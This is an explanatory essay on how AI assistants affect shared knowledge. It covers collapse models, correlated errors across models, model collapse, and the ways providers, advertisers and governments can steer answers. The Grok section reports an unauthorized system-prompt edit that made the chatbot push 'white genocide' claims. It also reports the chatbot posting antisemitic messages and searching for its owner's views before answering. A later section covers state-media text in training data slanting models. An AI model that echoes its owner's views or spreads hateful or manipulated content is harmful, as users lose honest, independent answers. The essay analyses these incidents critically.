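AI providers may hold some of the knowledge that no longer reaches public sites. When a programmer explains her bug to an assistant and reports which fix worked, the provider may keep the conversation and use it to improve its models. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe this as a shift of knowledge from public to private hands. This shift could give the leading providers an advantage, because competitors can train on public answers but not on another company's chats. The programmer's fix might still help other people, but only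 through that provider's products.

### Less precise advice and better pooling

The model's remedy is for a regulator to require AI providers to add random errors to personal advice, so that people have a reason to keep learning. If the stock of public knowledge had already fallen too far, the regulator would first suppress the advice completely until the stock recovered, then allow it up to the precision that gave the highest long-run welfare. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper, describes both phases as generally necessary, but in the paper itself the first phase is unnecessary if the stock is still high.

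A temporary ban works quickly in the worked example. If it begins when the stock is down to 0.43, people go back to learning, and the stock is above 1.1 two periods later. But this assumes that people can still learn as well as before. A beginner who has always delegated debugging may not be able to, and Stack Overflow's former experts may not come back to a nearly empty site.

The permanent cap is hard to recommend. A patient who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with her heart tablets would get a deliberately less reliable answer for the sake of future patients, which might harm her. People would also have good reason to switch to a provider that ignored the rule. The cap's welfare gain depends on unknown quantities, including α. At α = 2 in the example, even a precise AI leaves people better off than they were without one.

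Better pooling is easier to defend, because in the model anything that helps people share what they learn always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. The Stone Center's examples include public forums, professional networks and open repositories. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer argues that markets reward private predictions and neglect the work of checking claims. He suggests that universities, public agencies and communities of validators could look after shared knowledge and reward people for verifying it. For the programmer, pooling might mean an assistant that offers to remove private details from her fix and post it.

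But pooling becomes less effective as AI improves, because more precise advice leads people to make so little effort that there is hardly anything left to pool. In a community that already pools knowledge very well, with α = 1.2, pooling ten times as much would raise the AI precision it can tolerate by only about 0.9.

An AI could also help by giving people general knowledge as well as personal advice. Assistants already do this, for example when someone asks how two pieces of software interact. Acemoglu and colleagues consider an AI that improves pooling as it becomes more precise. With α = 1.2, general knowledge still vanishes in the long run unless each extra unit of AI precision multiplies pooling by more than about twelve. In this version of the model, only people discover things, so the AI can only spread what they have found.

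### People who contribute anyway

In the model, everyone is alike, and everyone stops learning when the private reward disappears. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real societies contain older experts whose main work is to preserve and pass on knowledge. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in every human population studied have kept working for their families after their childbearing years. These experts don't teach to improve their own decisions, so they still have a reason to teach when an AI gives their younger colleagues good advice.

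If such people add even a little to the stock each period, it can't reach zero. People who learn out of interest, such as a hobbyist who spends a weekend on a bug, have the same effect. Wikipedia relies on volunteers, which suggests that there are plenty of such people. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for something similar when they note that the minimum years of training required in medicine maintain a baseline of learning. But they treat this as a reason why effort might respond less to incentives, and don't include anyone who contributes regardless of incentives.

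If dedicated experts keep contributing whatever anyone else does, public knowledge no longer collapses completely, but how much else changes depends on how much they contribute. In the worked example without AI, everyone together added about 1.85 to the stock each period. If the experts add 0.5, a little over a quarter of that, and the AI has a precision of 2, decisions succeed 54% of the time in the long run, compared with 51% with the same experts but no AI. If the experts add only 0.05, success with AI falls to 36%.

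Robbins also assumes that experts will keep contributing when beginners stop. Stack Overflow gives some reason to doubt this, since its most active users posted less after ChatGPT arrived, and experts can't answer questions that nobody asks. Robbins proposes paid roles in fields such as medicine and law, where senior practitioners would check AI output and use its errors to improve standards and training data. These roles would depend less on an audience, and creating them seems a more practical way to protect general knowledge than making the advice worse.

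### AI that discovers things itself

AI systems might also produce new general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues model this by having AI contribute a fixed amount of "synthetic data" each period, which enters the law of motion in the same place as people's contributions. This keeps the stock of general knowledge above zero. More precise personal advice still lowers the stock by discouraging people from learning, but more AI discovery raises it. By the same arithmetic as for dedicated experts, an AI that added 0.5 a period would more than make up for the lost effort in the example.

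AI can contribute most where a computer can check the result. When a program plays a game against itself, the rules determine who won, and a proof checker can confirm every step of a proof. Elsewhere AI has no such check, and training models on unchecked AI output can make them worse, a problem called model collapse.

Mathematics is therefore a favorable case. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians have not yet had time to assess most of the work. Even a correct proof is not much use to the field until someone understands it and connects it to other results. Still, if a large share of the manuscripts hold up, it will be hard to argue that new general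 knowledge in mathematics has to come from human effort.

The programmer's bug falls between mathematics and medicine in how easily an answer can be checked. An AI agent can test a fix by running the code, but if the failure happens once a week, testing takes weeks, and the fix may work only on her system. Agents now do enough programming that they probably find many fixes that would help other people. Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers within about a week of ChatGPT's release, when they were often wrong. A programming site could instead follow X's Community Notes by letting agents propose fixes they had tested and having people rate them. But somebody would have to pay for the checking, and the agents' users would have to agree to publish the fixes.

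## Why a single shared source spreads the same errors

When everyone consults the same source, a community can lose the benefit of independent judgment even if it knows as much as before. Suppose 1,000 doctors each judge whether a new drug is safe to take with a common heart medicine. If they judge separately, many of their mistakes cancel out, and the majority is usually right more often than any one doctor. If they all ask the same assistant and accept its answer, they all repeat its mistakes, and the other 999 opinions add no information to the first.

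### What independence is worth

Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, and each person's error has variance σ². If their errors are independent, the error of the average has variance σ²/*n*, so a large group does very well. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the variance of the average is

σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*.

Setting this equal to σ²/*m* and solving for *m* gives the number of independent judgments that would be equally precise:

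*m* = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

If the correlation ρ between judgments is 0.3, ten judgments are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, and 1,000 to about 3.3. The equivalent number, *m*, cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many people are added. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for language models, showing that a group's combined error rate need not fall to zero as the group grows.

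*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. People's errors also overlap, because they read the same newspapers and attend the same schools, but the overlap is smaller. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so even 1,000 of them may be equivalent to only three to ten independent ones.

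### An aggregator that trains on its own users

People also pick up opinions from one another, and an AI that learns from those opinions can change whose views spread. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this by adding an AI aggregator to a standard model of social learning. Everyone in this model receives information at the start without effort, whereas people in the knowledge-collapse model decide how much effort to put into learning.

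Each person begins with a noisy estimate of some unknown number. The estimates are equally good, so the best possible answer is their simple average. In every later period, each person mixes her neighbors' beliefs with the aggregator's output:

*p*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ(*t*) + βᵢ *a*(*t*).

*T*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*, and βᵢ is how much she relies on the aggregator. Meanwhile the aggregator trains on what people now believe:

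*a*(*t*+1) = κ *a*(*t*) + (1 − κ) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*t*).

The training weight *w*ᵢ is how heavily person *i* counts in the training data. The persistence κ (ρ in the paper, renamed here because ρ already stands for correlation) is near 1 if the aggregator changes slowly and near 0 if it closely follows current opinion. The aggregator's first output is the weighted average of people's original estimates.

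Everyone eventually agrees on one number, with or without the AI, but that number may differ between the two cases. Acemoglu and colleagues ask which is closer to the simple average.

A two-person example, with invented numbers and results that are not findings from the paper, shows how the aggregator changes people's influence. Two people give their own and each other's opinions equal weight, so without AI each original estimate counts for half. They then start using an aggregator that trains only on the first person's opinions, with a reliance of 0.2 and a persistence of 0.5. If her estimate is 1 and the other person's is 0, their shared belief at any time equals the weight her estimate carries. After one period they both believe 0.5, but the aggregator still gives 1. Their belief then rises to 0.60, 0.63 and 0.64, settling at 9/14 (about 0.64). The aggregator has raised her weight from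 0.50 to 0.64, although the other person trusts her no more than before.

The loss of precision here is small, since the consensus is equivalent to 1.85 independent estimates instead of 2. The loss is much larger if the aggregator learns from a few people in a big population. If 1,000 people all weigh one another equally and the aggregator trains on only ten of them, the consensus under the same settings is equivalent to about 110 independent estimates.

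### Fast and slow updating

The paper's main result concerns two groups, a majority and a minority, whose members mostly talk to their own group. Majority members have more connections, so their views get too much weight even without AI. A well-designed aggregator could correct this.

Acemoglu and colleagues want a design that works even if its provider doesn't know exactly how divided the population is or who relies on the AI. They say that an aggregator *robustly improves* learning if it brings the consensus closer to the best answer at every level of segregation in a given range and for every combination of the two groups' reliance on the AI. They prove that a range of training weights achieves this if the aggregator's updating speed, κ, is below a threshold, but that almost no weights do if it is above the threshold.

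Their explanation is that a fast aggregator keeps retraining on opinions it has already shaped. Their formula also shows that as updating slows (κ approaches 1), the consensus approaches the training-weighted average of people's *original* estimates. In that case, a provider who weights each group by its size gets close to the best answer, however the groups talk to each other.

But slow updating preserves a bad mix of training data just as well as a good one. The table applies the formula to an invented case in which the majority is twice the size of the minority, people are ten times as likely to have a link within their group as across groups, and everyone's reliance is 0.2. It shows the weight of the majority's original estimates in the consensus. The best value is 67%, the majority's share of the population.

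| Majority's share of training weight | No AI | Fast updating (κ = 0.1) | Slow updating (κ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 78% | 72% | 69% |
| 90% | 78% | 84% | 88% |

Both aggregators help when the training data is balanced and do harm when it is skewed, and the slow one has the larger effect in each case. The fast aggregator's success with balanced data is consistent with the theorem, which requires improvement in every environment, not just this one.

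Giving extra weight to the minority is also a risky correction. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, when people rely on the AI only a little, the extra weight helps if the groups are moderately segregated but can make matters worse if they are well mixed or very separate.

The model leaves out much of how people correct mistakes. No new evidence arrives after the start, and nobody tests a belief against the world. People rely on the aggregator equally however wrong it is, and there is only one aggregator, which can't reason about or check the information it receives. These omissions make the model a better guide to questions that people settle mainly by talking, such as whether a neighborhood is safe, than to whether a bridge will hold. The threshold also can't be converted into a number of months between retrainings, because an assistant that searches the web for every answer arguably updates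 quickly even if its provider rarely retrains it.

### One aggregator or several

Acemoglu and colleagues then compare one global aggregator with two local ones. Suppose one group knows about the local hospitals and the other about local jobs. Each local aggregator handles one topic, trains only on the group that knows about it, and has more influence in that group than in the other. In the model, the two local aggregators always improve learning on both topics compared with having no aggregator, and replacing them with a single global one always makes learning worse on at least one topic.

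This result depends heavily on the assumption that the global aggregator must use the same training weights for both topics, so any weight that suits hospitals is wrong for jobs. A real language model may be able to draw mostly on medical writing for medical questions and on labor statistics for questions about jobs. If so, one provider could get much of the benefit of local aggregators. The comparison therefore supports matching sources to topics more strongly than it supports having many companies.

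### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using several AI assistants protects people less when the assistants make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models do this, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

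Some questions are harder than others, and some wrong answers are more tempting. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adjusting for these differences. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some became slightly negative. But the adjustment can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed unrelated because any question that all of them missed counted as hard. The similarity reappeared when they added other companies' models.

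Two AI assistants may both get a question wrong because it is hard or because they trained on the same text. The cause matters when deciding whether to blame AI companies for building models that are too alike, since people would also do badly on hard questions. It matters less to a patient who asks a second assistant about ibuprofen, because a wrong second opinion is no more useful to her in one case than in the other.

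Voting among models often disappoints for the same reason. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of its questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate. By the formula for *m*, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and when they all agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on such tasks. That comparison favors people, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

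### Newer models

Several results from 2026 suggest that the strongest models have more correlated errors than weaker ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt, then compared their choices with trusted labels. Across 400 pairs of responses, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average error correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had a correlation of 0.20.

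The three strong models still made fewer mistakes in common, because they were right 92% of the time and the small ones only 66%. Based on these averages, two strong models would both be wrong on about 5% of the pairs, and two small ones on about 16%. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the strong models were not much more accurate than the small ones (71% and 65%). Their higher correlation outweighed this small advantage, so two strong models would both be wrong on roughly 21% of the pairs, and two small ones on roughly 19%.

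Asking a second assistant helps, but far less than a user might expect when the two come from different companies. If one of the strong models is wrong on a pair from the first set, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. When two of them agree, they are wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 8% for one model alone. If their errors were independent, the rate for two agreeing models would be less than 1%.

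Adding five small models to six strong ones made the panel more diverse, but a panel of three models was more accurate. The eleven models were worth 3.8 independent judges, and their majority vote was right on 91.5% of the first set. The vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right on 93.3%. Hossain and colleagues also point out that the effective number of independent judges does not predict how accurate a vote will be.

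Correlations between pairs of models can underestimate how often every model fails on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave the same 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. Voting among the models cannot produce the right answer to these problems, because no model gave it. But the estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could easily be 3% or 8%.

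Not every comparison shows strong models failing together. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers on its 62 tasks, while the weaker models' errors correlated at 0.90. Hossain and colleagues compared strong models with small ones, not successive versions of the same model, so their result is better evidence about the effect of ability than about change over time.

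Nobody has firmly established why models share errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four models' mistakes about the world's writing systems leaned the same way, and attributed this to the text the whole field trains on. That is plausible, but companies also copy one another's training methods, and agreement between finished models fits either explanation.

### Similar answers to open questions

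Many requests have no correct answer, and similar responses to these reduce variety rather than accuracy. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different companies' models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

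A score of 0.8 sounds extreme compared with the scores for unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues give no other reference point. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, scored pairs of responses that answered the same request with clearly different ideas. These pairs scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the original score reflects the fact that both responses answer the same request.

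Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the original study did not compare models with people. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so may just be copying them faithfully. Other work partly fills this gap. Kim and colleagues report that Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that language models' responses on creative tasks were much more alike than people's. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers who could take ideas from a language model produced stories that readers rated more highly than those of unaided writers, but the assisted stories resembled one another more.

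Users can get some variety back by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the responses varied much more on the study's measures. But the number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Specialized models may also help. Peter, Simperl and Devlin found in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) that these models can preserve a broader range of perspectives on climate change.

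### When output becomes input

A model's answers can end up in the text that trains its successors, which can cause a decline called model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024 and found that rare cases disappear first. Suppose 1% of texts mention an unusual side effect of a drug, and a new model trains on 100 texts that the previous model wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the side effect. In that case, the new model has no examples of the side effect to learn from, and neither does any model that trains only on the new model's output. Larger samples make such a loss less likely in any one generation.

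Keeping the original human texts limits the damage. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two ways of training successive models. Errors kept growing when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but leveled off when the output was added to the human data. In the example, the texts that mention the side effect would stay in the collection. But those texts can't include human experience with a drug that reaches patients next year, so people have to keep publishing new ones.

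People's beliefs can go through the same loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) suggests that people and language models may confirm each other's views until a whole population confidently believes something false. In the paper's model, this requires both a feedback loop and too much trust in the AI. For example, someone who is 75% sure of a claim gives it odds of three to one. If an assistant repeats her view back to her and she counts this as fresh evidence of equal strength, her odds become nine to one and she is 90% sure. After another round she is 96% sure, although she has learned nothing new about the claim.

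Their evidence that this happens in real use is weaker. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they found that the variety of concepts fell around the release of new model versions, which they describe as partial support for the hypothesis. Variety would also fall if people all learned the truth, so the drop does not show that false beliefs spread. The timing could also reflect changes in who used the chatbot or what they used it for.

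### What a common source can correct

The case for a common source is that people share many errors without one too. For example, many of the people who worked alone on the short reasoning problems described earlier gave the same tempting wrong answers. An accurate assistant could correct thousands of them at once. It could also give people who disagree about a policy the same figures to argue from, although the studies above don't test whether it does.

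Economists call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none, though some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

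In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest model from each of five companies. These models agreed with each other more than randomly selected ones did, but their better judgment outweighed the loss of diversity. Applicants who found work did best, on average, when every firm used the same model, because the top-ranked applicants could choose among several offers. But firms did worse when they all used one randomly chosen model than under any other arrangement that used AI.

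A shared source also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose 1,000 people are each right 70% of the time on their own, and an assistant is right 95% of the time. When they answer independently, about 300 are wrong on any given question. If they all follow the assistant, the average falls to 50 per question. But on one question in 20, all 1,000 are wrong together, with no disagreement to alert them to the mistake.

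A few independent people could provide that warning. If 21 of them worked alone and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right about 97% of the time, slightly more often than the assistant. Real people's errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Most people could still use the common source if a small group checked it by other means and had a way to tell the rest when they disagreed with it.

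## Who can change what an AI system tells people

When many people rely on one assistant, whoever can change its answers can change what all of them hear. An encyclopedia publisher who revises an entry has to issue a new edition, which readers can compare with the old one. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so a user who gets a different reply next month can't compare it with the first unless she saved it, and she may think the answer changed because she phrased the question differently.

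### Six places to change an answer

The table lists the main places where someone can change an answer. The times are rough.

| Where | Who can act | How fast | Who is affected | Can outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The provider, and anyone who publishes or withholds text in bulk | Months | Everyone who uses the model, including through other companies' products | Rarely, because most providers keep their data private |
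| Post-training and written rules | The provider | Days to months | The same people | Sometimes, by comparing versions |
| System prompt | The provider, or a business that builds on the model | Minutes | Everyone who uses that product | Yes if the company publishes it, otherwise only from odd answers |
| Retrieval and ranking | The provider, search companies and site owners | Minutes to days | People whose questions trigger a search | Partly, from the links in the answer |
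| Advertising | The provider and advertisers | Minutes to days | People who see ads | Labeled ads are obvious, but a slanted answer is not |
| Stored memory | The provider and the user | At once | One user | Almost never |

Some developers use their control over training data openly. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the makers of a model for European languages filtered Russian state propaganda out of their data. They argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views on topics such as LGBT rights, so Russian web pages on those topics mostly repeat the state's position. This is a defensible political judgment, and outsiders can assess it because the developers published it.

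Post-training gives a provider more precise control. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, so outsiders can complain when a model breaks the rules. But a rule against taking sides on contested issues doesn't specify which issues are contested, and the provider decides that when it trains the model.

The system prompt is the quickest to change, since someone only has to edit text. Retrieval can affect answers just as much. If a search about ibuprofen returns only the manufacturer's pages, even an unbiased model will probably repeat the manufacturer's view. A patient reading the answer can follow its links but can't see which pages the software left out.

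Advertising gives another party a financial interest in an AI system's answers. When OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers' content. Users can check the first two promises by looking at the screen. The third is much harder because an answer slightly biased towards an advertiser's painkiller would look like an ordinary recommendation, though this difficulty is no reason to think OpenAI has broken its promise.

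The notes an AI system stores about a user affect only that user's answers. A note that a patient takes a beta blocker should make the answers she gets safer, but notes about what she fears or whom she trusts could help someone persuade her. If she and a friend ask the same question and get different answers, neither can tell whether stored notes, chance or deliberate steering caused the difference.

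An individual user could not detect a small change at any of these points. Suppose an update makes a model favor one side of an issue in 55% of its answers instead of 50%. A user would need to compare about 1,600 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Grok in May and July 2025

The best-documented case concerns Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to people on X. In February 2025, according to PolitiFact, users found that someone had altered Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation so that it wouldn't name Musk.

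On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) mentions one about a baseball player's statistics, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions one about a wrestling match. CNBC got similar replies in its own tests. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

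xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. It then announced that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, monitor the bot constantly and stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. It did not say who had made the change or how, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out.

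The July episode began with changes that xAI did authorize. On 4 July, Musk announced that the company had improved Grok "significantly". Over that weekend, xAI added instructions to Grok's public prompt to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) reported that by 8 July users were complaining that Grok had shifted to the right. In one reply, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute.

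The same day, Grok posted antisemitic messages that praised Hitler. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening, and Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The company later apologized. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it published the new prompt.

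That explanation may be true, but it is probably incomplete. xAI also removed the permission to make politically incorrect claims from the prompt of Grok 3, the version then in use, so it apparently had not ruled out the weekend's changes as a cause. The episode also exposed a weakness in the promise xAI had made in May, because the old instructions entered through a separate part of the software and someone who read the published prompt would probably not have seen them.

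Musk soon found that changing the system prompt was not enough to fix Grok. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the underlying model (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the post). He expected the next one to be much better.

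### What the published prompts revealed

Publishing the prompts let outsiders measure their effect. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under the prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, as FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports.

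A provider can also change a single answer more precisely. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, its answer was misinformation and disinformation. Musk objected and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's answer later changed to low fertility rates, which is Musk's view, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

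A model can also reflect its owner's views without being instructed to. Grok 4, which came out that July, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Its published prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides and did not mention Musk's opinions, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), when people asked "What do you think?", the model looked up what xAI or Musk had said to match the company's position. xAI added an instruction for Grok to rely on independent analysis instead.

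If this explanation is right, nobody ordered the behavior, and reading the prompt would not have revealed it. Users found it because Grok displayed its searches. If the model had instead learned Musk's positions in training, there would have been no searches for users to see.

### An encyclopedia from the same provider

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that its language model writes. Elon Musk had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda" and promised an alternative that would tell the whole truth. xAI now produces both an assistant and a reference work that someone might use to check the assistant's answers.

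Grokipedia's first edition had 885,279 articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found in *What did Elon change?* that 56% of them carried a notice saying that they adapted Wikipedia's text. The rest differed more from Wikipedia, especially on politicians and controversial topics. About 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles.

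That comparison uses Wikipedia's own list to judge Grokipedia. Grokipedia's articles also cite about twice as many sources, so each has more chances to include a bad one, and Triedman works part-time for the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm. But a separate set of reliability ratings gave a similar result. Sites with very low scores made up only about 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share of Wikipedia's.

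The political slant of Musk's Grokipedia varies with the politician. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) used a program to estimate whether the author of each sentence in a biography seemed to support conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, Grokipedia's version seemed more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans. The average for 590 Democrats hardly differed between the two sites, but the biographies of those with the most liberal voting records in Congress seemed more liberal on Grokipedia. A given difference in voting record went with about twice as large a difference in apparent slant on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.

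They suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, which would not require an order from Musk. They also compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily with 31 in similar races where it had not. They found no significant extra slant, but the groups are too small to rule out a modest one. The program also can't distinguish an author who shares a politician's views from one who describes them at length.

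Few people outside xAI can correct Grokipedia's articles. Readers may suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to accept them, and by February 2026 it was also making most of the suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) found that the editing process had halted around 24 April. By August there were about six million articles, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*, and readers were still submitting suggestions. PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24 leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck* reports a backlog of 13,002 suggestions.

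Earlier, on 14 March, xAI had rewritten many articles at once. Lawfare reports that the rewrite cut the links between suggestions and the text they referred to, so the site listed some accepted edits as rejected. On Wikipedia, anyone can look up who changed a sentence and when. The rewrite made Grokipedia's record of its own changes less accurate, which makes steering harder to detect even if xAI never intended that.

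Grokipedia's articles also reach people who never visit the site. By March 2026, AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times, according to figures from DiResta and Robertson that Koch and Posztos repeat. Without the total number of citations, it is hard to tell whether this is a large share. But someone who switches from Grok to another assistant may still get answers based on xAI's encyclopedia.

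### What governments require

A government can impose conditions on many providers at once. China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity, as well as discrimination and false information. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The government says the rules aim to promote the technology's healthy development and protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights.

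The United States has used its power as a customer to influence what language models say. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Its stated reason is that ideological agendas make AI output less accurate. Its main example of such an agenda is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it also cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

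In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documentation about their models. The order lets vendors meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing information such as system prompts, and discourages agencies from demanding the model's parameters.

The American order is much narrower than the Chinese rules, since companies may still offer the public whatever they like. It might also make steering easier to see, because it rewards disclosure. But there is no agreed test of neutrality, and officials gain some influence over answers by judging which ones are ideological. A company that doesn't want to maintain a separate model for the government may give everyone the version that officials prefer.

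### State media in the training data

A government can also influence AI systems that it doesn't regulate, by controlling what its country's newspapers print. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this process for China. They compared 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. About 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with those articles, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

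Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other websites had copied the rest, so a provider that excluded official Chinese sites would still have trained on most of this material.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2, a small open-weight model, extra training on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. In one example, the extra training changed the answer from describing China as an autocracy to describing it as a democracy.

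Commercial models behave consistently with this. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they favored each language's answers about equally often. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended to portray a government more favorably in its own language where the press was less free.

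The Llama experiment makes it plausible that state media caused the slant in commercial models, but no single piece of this evidence proves it, because the models' training data is secret and people who write in Chinese may simply view China more favorably. Waight and colleagues repeated several of the audits on newer models and got similar results. Messing, a member of the team, reports that the newer models also complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the older ones did, though this may only mean that they memorize their training text better.

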